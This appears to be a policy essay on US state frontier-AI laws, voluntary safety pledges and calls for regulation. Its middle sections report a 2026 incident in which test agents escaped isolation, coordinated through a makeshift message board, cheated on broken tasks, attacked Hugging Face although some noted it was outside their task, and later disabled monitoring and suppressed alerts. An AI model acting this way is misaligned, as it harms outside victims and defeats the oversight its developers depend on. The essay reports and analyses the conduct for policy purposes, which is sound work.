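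Under the Illinois law, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on its findings. It can read unredacted versions of documents the company published with redactions. Its main task is to determine whether the company has complied with the law, which includes following the company's own framework. If a framework promises to test each new model's hacking abilities before employees use the model widely, an auditor can check whether the company ran the test in time without a theory of what makes an advanced model safe. But if the framework promises only a weak test and the company runs it, the auditor can truthfully report that the company complied.

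Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore complains that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A company also has a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one. The duty to publish limits this somewhat, because outsiders can compare companies' frameworks, and a company that materially changes its own must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

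The fines under California's SB 53 are small. The maximum per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of at least $10 million for a model just above its spending threshold, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 doesn't require harm, so the state can act earlier, but only with smaller fines.

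These laws adopt only part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal. Revenue helps determine which companies have duties, but most of the duties concern models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer's framework does not have to cover a small but capable model like o1-mini. California's whistleblower rules are broader, because they protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger from any of their company's general-purpose models.

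### Three developers under the revenue test

OpenAI meets the test because its revenue is far above $500 million. The test counts revenue of every kind, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would have the same duties as OpenAI. It also adds the revenue of companies under common control, so Google would still be covered if it put its AI research in a subsidiary with no sales. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer or both have the same controlling owner.

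Safe Superintelligence is a harder case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024 to build superintelligence without selling other products first. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion but had no product. At $1 per 10^18 operations, the $3 billion would pay for 30 training runs of 10^26 operations.

If a company like this trained a model above the threshold, it would be a frontier developer but not a large one. In California it would have to report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. When it released a model, it would also have to publish a short report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It would not need a framework, and it would not have to report the risks of using its models internally to the state, even though it would do almost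 nothing else with them.

SB 53's penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer could fail to report an incident without risking that fine. The attorney general might still be able to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices generally. New York and Illinois also penalize only large developers for failing to file reports.

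New York's original trigger would have covered such a company once it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing, but the amendments exempted it from most of the Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger might not cover it either, because a company with $3 billion could spend $900 million a year for three years without reaching $1 billion in any year. A law could cover both kinds of company by applying to any frontier developer with high revenue or high research spending, and setting the spending threshold well below $1 billion.

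A company that isn't selling anything exposes fewer people to its models. That is a reason to give it lighter duties at release, but not a good reason to exempt it from security and internal-use duties, because a model without customers can still be stolen or escape.

The revenue test also takes effect late. If a company earns nothing in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027, it takes on the duties of a large developer in January 2028. By then it may have been selling a frontier model for a year.

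A foreign developer's revenue matters only if one of its models exceeds the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V3 took about a thirtieth of that to train, so it would not bring DeepSeek under any of the three laws even if the company had billions of dollars of American revenue. If a larger foreign company such as Alibaba trained a model above the threshold, its location would not exempt it. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention where the company is based, and New York's law applies to models that operate even partly in the state. None of the three laws counts only American revenue.

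Enforcing the laws abroad would be harder. A court needs jurisdiction over the company, and the state needs some way to collect the fine. A foreign company with American customers and offices risks its American business if it ignores a judgment, but one that only publishes free models for download may have no assets in the United States to seize.

### Whether to accept an imperfect law

In June 2025, while Hochul was deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued against it in Lawfare. Salib (2025) replied in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, which LawAI republished. At that time, the bill still required developers to use "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster.

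By Salib's account, Frazier made four objections:

- The penalties might be too small for large companies and too large for small ones.
- New York's attorney general had limited resources and might use them badly.
- Terms such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous.
- There might not be enough independent auditors.

Dean Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein had objected to SB 1047 for mostly similar reasons. They also worried that one state's attitude to risk might not represent the country's. All three critics agreed that AI could cause large disasters and that some targeted regulation was necessary, but they wanted a uniform federal law and a ban on state laws.

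Salib replied that most of these objections would apply to any law, since every statute contains some vague terms and every enforcement agency has limited resources. He added that vague terms can even help when nobody yet knows which precautions are best, because companies can choose those that interfere least with innovation. He thought the critics needed to describe a better law and give some reason to think Congress would pass it, and he found that they had done little of either. Because he considers most proposed AI laws "horrible", he thought rejecting one of the better ones would probably lead to a worse law or none.

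His argument that a federal law would probably be worse is weak, because he treats such a law as a random draw from the bills in Congress, and the bills that pass are not a random sample. His argument about delay is stronger. Language models had gone from curiosities to programming at an elite level in about four years, and he saw no prospect of a federal safety law under an administration that opposed one. He added that one state law can't create a patchwork, and that Congress could still override the states if their laws began to conflict. But removing bad state laws may be harder than he suggested, since the ban on state AI laws that Congress was then considering failed within weeks.

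Salib also predicted that other states might copy a well-drafted law instead of inventing incompatible ones, and they largely did. New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, and Illinois used the same definitions. Reporting deadlines differ, and Illinois requires an extra audit, but companies can use much the same framework in all three states.

However, the states copied California's weaker law, not the bill Salib defended. New York responded to the complaint about "appropriate" safeguards by amending its law to remove the duty to have them. Copying also spread a flaw in California's law, so a well-funded laboratory without revenue now avoids most duties in three states. Fixing that would take action by all three legislatures or a federal law. This partly supports the prematurity argument's premise that bad rules persist, although a threshold is easier to amend than a licensing system.

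### The first year of California's law

SB 53 made safety frameworks, previously voluntary, a legal duty for large developers. According to the law's findings, the major developers already had frameworks, so the fact that a company has one is weak evidence that the law changed its behaviour. Anthropic, for example, published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025 but had published voluntary safety policies since 2023. The more important change is that the state can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework.

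The public cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public records requests. The office's first anonymized summary is due on 1 January 2027, as is the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports.

The first prominent allegation of a violation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with the release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high, and Midas argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI said its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied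 with the law.

Midas answered that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The dispute was about what OpenAI had promised, which a court could settle by reading the framework, but under SB 53 the court could not decide whether the promised safeguards were good enough.

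California took stronger action after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and then served a subpoena about this and other incidents. He said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks by their models even "during model testing and development". Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but he signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

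Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law, both claims under much older law. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and points to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. No court has tested the allegations, and there was no sign by mid-November that any court had imposed a penalty under SB 53.

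The older laws give Bonta stronger remedies than SB 53 does. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for fines and does not mention court orders to change how a company tests its models. Bonta's office counts at least 80 incidents, and even if each were a separate violation, the fines for 80 would total at most $80 million.

OpenAI may not have had to report the breach of Hugging Face under SB 53. Most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were in a test of hacking, so lawyers could argue about whether the test was designed to elicit what they did. A later discovery fits the definition better. The Associated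 Press reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

Bonta says the full extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If Bonta is right, then after ten months under SB 53, a law written to make developers more transparent, the state's chief law enforcement officer still had no clear account of what had happened. SB 53 relies on companies to describe their own risks. The Illinois law provides for outside auditors with access to unredacted safety documents, but they will not start work until 2028.

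## The Hugging Face breach and the record of voluntary restraint

California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which also shows how far AI companies restrain themselves when no law requires it. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI twice stopped some of its most valuable training. But it had failed to act on warnings before the attack, and it alone decided when to resume training.

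### The warnings and the attack

OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to find out the most the models could do. It relied on isolation to keep the agents, copies of a model working through tasks on their own, away from the internet and from each other. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, also took part. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

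| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a message for other agents, and a makeshift message board grew from it | No one at OpenAI, as far as its reports show |
| 26 May | Agents gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended | An internal team noticed at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff, who advised that the test could continue |
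| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Security staff, though their leaders did not know how much the agents were communicating |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which contained the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
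| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part | Everyone |

OpenAI let two outside groups that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but continued anyway. The agents had misunderstood the scoring, and according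 to OpenAI the attack did not improve their results. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) faults OpenAI for missing some warnings and not acting on others. The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the attack, is the most troubling because on-call staff worked out that agents were messaging each other and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

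The alert looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time, and a company that stopped for every odd event would get little testing done. Still, nobody needed a theory of safe AI to stop this test. A company could require a test to end when agents leave their assigned environment, and to restart only after senior staff know why they left. An inspector could check whether the company had followed the rule. The prematurity argument has little force against such a legal duty, because it covers what staff do after an alarm, and they can comply without understanding the model's goals.

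Hugging Face detected the attack without OpenAI's help. By the time it publicly disclosed the intrusion, it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realized they were investigating the same event. OpenAI then told the public quickly, within about a day, but for a week after the attack ended it had not known that its own models were responsible.

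### Two pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI first suspended any research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. By 25 July it had stopped all work on the research model behind the attack. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted, so OpenAI had paused only its riskiest work.

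OpenAI had a separate worry about Astra, its next major model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety policy. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI slowed work on Astra while it added safeguards.

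OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, confirmed that Astra was at the critical level but described it as the company's best-behaved model. OpenAI had built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their work. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never tried.

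On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other work that let them use tools. Eight days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

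Both training pauses have ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the second lasted 11 days, until 1 October. OpenAI did not announce its end until 23 October, so for three weeks the public had no way of knowing that the pause was over. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, the company now trains its most advanced models offline, on stored copies of web pages.

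Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the new environment and repaired the flaws they found. Outsiders have confirmed little of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

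The events of August and September also show that the lack of a safety theory does matter when deciding when to resume. Deciding to stop was fairly easy, since agents had attacked another company. To resume, OpenAI had to judge whether its models and containment were good enough. It decided on 28 August that they were, and within a month another model had got out. The September escape was minor and OpenAI caught it, so the August decision may not have been reckless. Even so, an official who had to approve the restart would have had no better test than the company did.

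### Anthropic's incidents and its weaker pledge

Anthropic disclosed its own breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that one model had published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

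Anthropic had no outstanding promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, had committed it to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. The company dropped that commitment in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

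There is a reasonable argument for the change. If a careful developer stops and the others don't, the most advanced models will come from less careful companies, and the careful one will have less money for safety research and less influence over the industry. But the new condition removes most of the pledge's value. Only one company at a time can have a significant lead, and when several are close together, none does. A close race is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners, so the revised policy requires least of Anthropic when outsiders most need protection.

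Anthropic's policy change is the clearest support for two premises of the case for legislation, that competition puts developers who show restraint at a disadvantage and that a developer can withdraw a pledge when it becomes burdensome. The policy had been one of the best-known voluntary commitments in the industry, and Anthropic needed nobody's permission to change it. Yet the company paused some work that summer, after dropping the old promise. It responded to real harm better than its policy required, which is a reason not to judge companies by their documents alone.

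### How much the pauses prove

The pauses show that competition does not make every unilateral pause impossible, and they support the view that companies can be trusted to restrain themselves. OpenAI has strong competitors and still gave up weeks of training, at what it called "great cost". Its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computation as the model activity it covers. OpenAI also held back a new model and published a 37-page technical report with many embarrassing details.

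However, the restraint was less voluntary than it looks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own safety policy required the slowdown on Astra, and under SB 53 California can fine a large developer that violates its published framework. The training pauses are better evidence of voluntary restraint, because OpenAI presented its new safeguards as going beyond that policy. OpenAI also insisted that the safeguards were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

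OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. Between 13 and 19 July its agents had attacked the company's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. Any company would want to secure its computers against that, whatever it thought about the public. The case for legislation concerns dangers that fall mainly on other people, so OpenAI's response to the breach is weak evidence of how it would treat those dangers. The two training pauses were also short, totalling 25 days. The largest run waited longer, but nobody outside the company can say how much these interruptions will delay its next model.

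Voluntary disclosure has a mixed record too. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, but the public knows nothing about most of it. In September the Associated Press reported that agents had probed US government websites over the summer. The European Commission complained that it had learned of some incidents from the press.

The METR investigation was the most open part of OpenAI's response, but it depended on the company's invitation, and its terms limited what it could examine. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. The earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of events were out of scope. So the investigators could describe what the agents did,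 but not assess why OpenAI had let the test continue.

METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records. It says that OpenAI was very forthcoming, invited the researchers back twice, and removed nothing else important to their conclusions without METR noting it in the report. METR also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings, and there is no sign that they are wrong, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to consider whether a harsh report would affect future invitations.

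METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted a law requiring companies to accept outside investigators after sufficiently severe incidents. The commenter's model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. Airlines and manufacturers give it technical help, but the board can demand evidence and writes its own conclusions. Such a law could take effect now, because investigators can establish what happened in a crash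 or a breach without knowing how to prevent every future one.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force, President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summarized part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

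Each company promised four things, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes:

- "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to make sure they do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways"
- an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
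- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all this and receive the reports

The companies will also meet to agree on standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that they accepted it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The four promises do not explain what makes a control robust, which models count as frontier models, or how independent an auditor must be if the company chooses and pays it. The auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so a developer with weak controls that work as designed could pass. The Illinois audits have a similar weakness, but their auditors must at least be financially independent.

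The accord would probably have changed little in July. OpenAI already had monitoring, which raised an alert, and staff whose job was to fix problems. On 5 and 6 July those staff believed they had fixed this one. A board committee can't act on a problem that the company's own security leaders haven't recognized. The promise of an outside auditor is the most useful of the four, since METR and Redwood found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed, but only if the auditor gets the kind of access they had. None of the promises has a deadline or a penalty, and none obliges a company to stop a test, warn a victim, publish the auditor's findings or tell the government about an incident.

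The promise that models will not hack other systems is surprisingly strict, because a company breaks it whenever a model does so, regardless of the company's efforts to prevent it. If the promise were law, OpenAI would have broken it in July however careful it had been. Because it is unenforceable, it mostly gives critics something to cite. It could still have some legal effect, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public. The FTC could easily bring a case against a signatory that never hired an auditor, but it would find it much harder to do so against a company whose controls were just not very robust.

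The accord covers only companies that choose to sign it. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Neither Safe Superintelligence nor any Chinese developer signed. Nvidia did, but it mainly sells chips.

Supporters of the accord can say that it got six rival companies to accept outside audits years before Illinois will require them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it "a significant positive step". That depends on whether the audits happen and whether anyone outside the companies sees the results. In July 2023, President Biden obtained similar voluntary promises, including security testing by outside experts before release, from seven companies, but they did not prevent the incidents of 2026.

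### What the law required in July

The main federal law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is poorly suited to the breach. It generally applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization, and no one at OpenAI seems to have intended this. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". Hugging Face could sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent, but it could recover at most its own losses. The damage was limited, but that is little evidence of how bad the next such incident might be.

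State data breach laws generally require the company that held leaked personal information to notify the people affected, so here the duty would have fallen on the victim. No federal statute specified how AI developers should contain a model during testing.

SB 53 was the only state law in force on frontier developers, because the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. It required OpenAI to follow its own framework but set no standard for isolating agents during a test, and OpenAI may not have had to report the breach under it.

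The AI Act's duties already applied to OpenAI in the European Union, but the attack took place three weeks before the Commission could enforce them. It is also disputed whether the duties cover an unreleased model. Even if they don't, OpenAI can't dismiss the whole affair as an experiment with an unreleased prototype, because the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, although with fewer safeguards than customers get.

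The laws aimed at large developers all cover OpenAI, so thresholds were not the problem this time. The breach also gives some support to focusing on rich companies, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests, and few others can afford to run advanced models on that scale. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A small company could then run a similar test behind weaker barriers, and it would fall below every threshold in the American state laws.

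### The legal aftermath

Officials have mostly responded by investigating under general powers. In early September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into the breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A congressional inquiry can compel testimony and embarrass a company, but it can't impose a fine.

On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. The inquiry was not simply a response to the breach, since it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role, according to Axios in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). The agency has powers over unfair and deceptive practices, which are better suited to a company that misleads its customers than to one that loses control of an experiment.

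The European Commission has sent both companies questions without opening a formal investigation. California has gone furthest, filing a lawsuit on 16 November. Because the state is relying on public nuisance and unfair competition law, a judge may have to decide how carefully a developer should contain its agents before any legislature does. The ruling would set a legal standard for AI development, but only months or years after the breach. The standard would also come from a single dispute and be based largely on evidence that OpenAI and its opponents chose to present.

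## The press argument that only law will stop the labs

After the Hugging Face breach, many journalists and guest writers concluded that AI companies would not restrain themselves enough unless the law made them. The journalist Garrison Lovely had already made a careful version of this argument in 2024, and the 2026 pieces mostly add incidents and testimony from people inside the companies.

### Lovely's case against voluntary pledges

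In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, Nathan Robinson interviewed Lovely for the magazine Current Affairs soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Lovely said that American AI policy relied on promises with no penalty for breaking them, while safety work takes a company time and money.

Lovely's main example was OpenAI's Superalignment team. In July 2023 the company gave itself four years to work out how to align a superintelligent system with human values, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had at the time. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. Both of its leaders left, and one complained that products had taken priority over safety. Lovely also cited a report that the team never received its 20%. This is good evidence about pledges because the promise was specific enough for outsiders to check.

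A senior employee at one of the companies told Lovely that voluntary commitments would work until somebody came close to human-level AI, when the incentive to be first would become too strong. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which fits that forecast, but OpenAI paused training twice later that year, which is some evidence against it.

Lovely also answered the objection that AI is too new to regulate. He pointed out that the technology is much older than ChatGPT, which is true but doesn't help much, because nobody knows how to make an advanced system safe. He argued more convincingly that companies and official standards bodies could agree on best practices and revise them over time, and that a company that ignored them would have to pay for any damage its model did.

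Lovely also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers. A company that finds a model dangerous can run different tests until one gives a reassuring result, and in 2024 an employee who reported this risked their career. Lawmakers can protect that employee without a theory of safe AI, because the employee only has to know what the company did. Lovely hoped such national rules would lead to an agreement between the United States and China, since he considered competition between countries even more dangerous than between companies.

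In August 2026, over 1,100 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Lovely replied in Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* that a "pause button" had been his own main recommendation for most of the time he was writing his book, but that he now wanted to stop the whole project. The following month, the Guardian published his *We have started losing control of AI*, with a headline that called for shutting AI down. A workable safety theory would remove only some of his objections, because he also opposes the goal of building machines that can replace all human labour and doubts that such machines could be good for a world with so many despots.

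### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Other writers called for government action before the autumn. In March 2026 the AI researcher David Krueger wrote in a guest commentary for Fortune (2026) that the public could not rely on the companies and had to demand protection from them and from the government. But many journalists had other priorities. A New York Times writer, in an article The Star ran as *When AI goes rogue* (2026), admits meeting a prominent critic of superintelligence in May but not writing about it, because unemployment and other issues seemed more pressing. The breach changed that, and on 27 July the columnist Anita Chabria complained in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* that officials were treating the attack as a mistake they could learn from without new laws.

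The largest wave of articles followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which he announced on 8 September. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff expressed more fear in private than in the press. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that the post received more than 172 million views.

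Coxon said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He said people at Anthropic understood this well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over 'out of control' AI fears* quotes him as saying that Anthropic was "locked in a race".

Current employees supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Three days after Coxon's announcement, Joe Benton resigned from an Anthropic safety team. Choe's *Sounding an AI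 Alarm* quotes his explanation that safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race", and that less conscientious people will replace them if they leave, but they may take part in enormous harm if they stay.

Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, but that he feared AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise. Forlini (2026) objected in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon did not say what anyone was supposed to do. Coxon did raise the possibility of "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", but did not say who would impose it or what would end it.

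### The argument in steps

On 11 September the New York Times published an opinion piece by the journalist Stephen Witt, which cited agents that break out of containment, collude and attack other computers. In The Nation, the journalist David Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, compared the reports of escaped agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to cockroaches, because someone who sees one can expect more. These pieces share most of an argument:

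1. A few rich companies are racing to build superintelligence.
2. Their own staff say that it could be catastrophic for everybody.
3. A company that slows down alone falls behind, so companies abandon their promises when keeping them becomes costly.
4. Only a government can make all of them slow down together.
5. Therefore the government should do so by law.

The writers have good evidence that the companies are racing, because Coxon and Benton worked at one of them and the leading companies hardly deny it. Lovely did the most to show that pledges fail, while most of the others assert it or infer it from the incidents.

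The staff's warnings are strong evidence of what they believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI safety researcher, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Week. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is compatible with that, but neither man has a tested method for calculating such a number. The incidents are firmer evidence, though of a smaller danger. They show that companies can lose control of their agents, but not that agents could kill everyone.

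The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, argues that hacking a website is very different from hacking a power station because most critical US infrastructure is physically separate from the internet. That separation offers less protection than the article implies. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a major fuel pipeline for several days as a precaution after criminals attacked its business network. UnHerd (2026) lists the plagues, ice ages and bombs that humanity has survived, but these are a poor guide to the threat from a superintelligence because, unlike a superintelligence, they could not plan.

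However, the argument doesn't depend on extinction. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, the scientist Gary Marcus (2026) says he thinks people are too widely dispersed and too resilient to die out, but he still wants the public to boycott the products because the companies admit to the danger and have no serious plan for it. His boycott is also a possible way to slow the companies down without a government. Most of the writers assert that only a government can do this, without considering employees, customers or insurers, though Robinson allows that a strong union might.

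The Week quotes Vice President JD Vance's reply: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." The payoffs in Katja Grace's example of two competing developers help explain why someone might be sincerely afraid and still continue. The table shows what a developer can expect from each choice if the chance of catastrophe is 10% or 70%.

| | You build | You pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, and the rival builds | −2 | −10 |
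| 10%, and the rival passes | 7 | 0 |
| 70%, and the rival builds | −8 | −10 |
| 70%, and the rival passes | −5 | 0 |

With these invented payoffs, a selfish developer at 10% does better by building, regardless of what the rival does. At 70% it does better by not building, but only if the rival doesn't build either. Vance's advice assumes that a company can make itself safe by stopping alone, but a law can help even when every competitor already fears the technology.

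### The laws the writers ask for

The writers agree much more about the problem than about the law they want.

| Writer | Role | What the government should do |
|---|---|---|
| Lovely in 2024 | Journalist | Make companies liable if they ignore best practices, protect whistleblowers and seek an agreement with China |
| Lovely in 2026 | Journalist | Stop the attempt to build AGI |
| Krueger | AI researcher and guest writer | Prevent superintelligent rogue AI |
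| Chabria | Columnist | Pass the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on safety standards and audits, in a strong form |
| Witt | Journalist | Pause AI research globally, investigate incidents and monitor training runs |
| Futrelle | Journalist | "Regulate aggressively" |

Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* reports that Witt favours a global pause on AI research and development. But he also wrote that a global ban would have ruinous side effects, because investors have already put more than a trillion dollars into AI. A pause long enough to matter would cause many of the same losses, so he needs to explain how long it should last and how governments would limit the damage.

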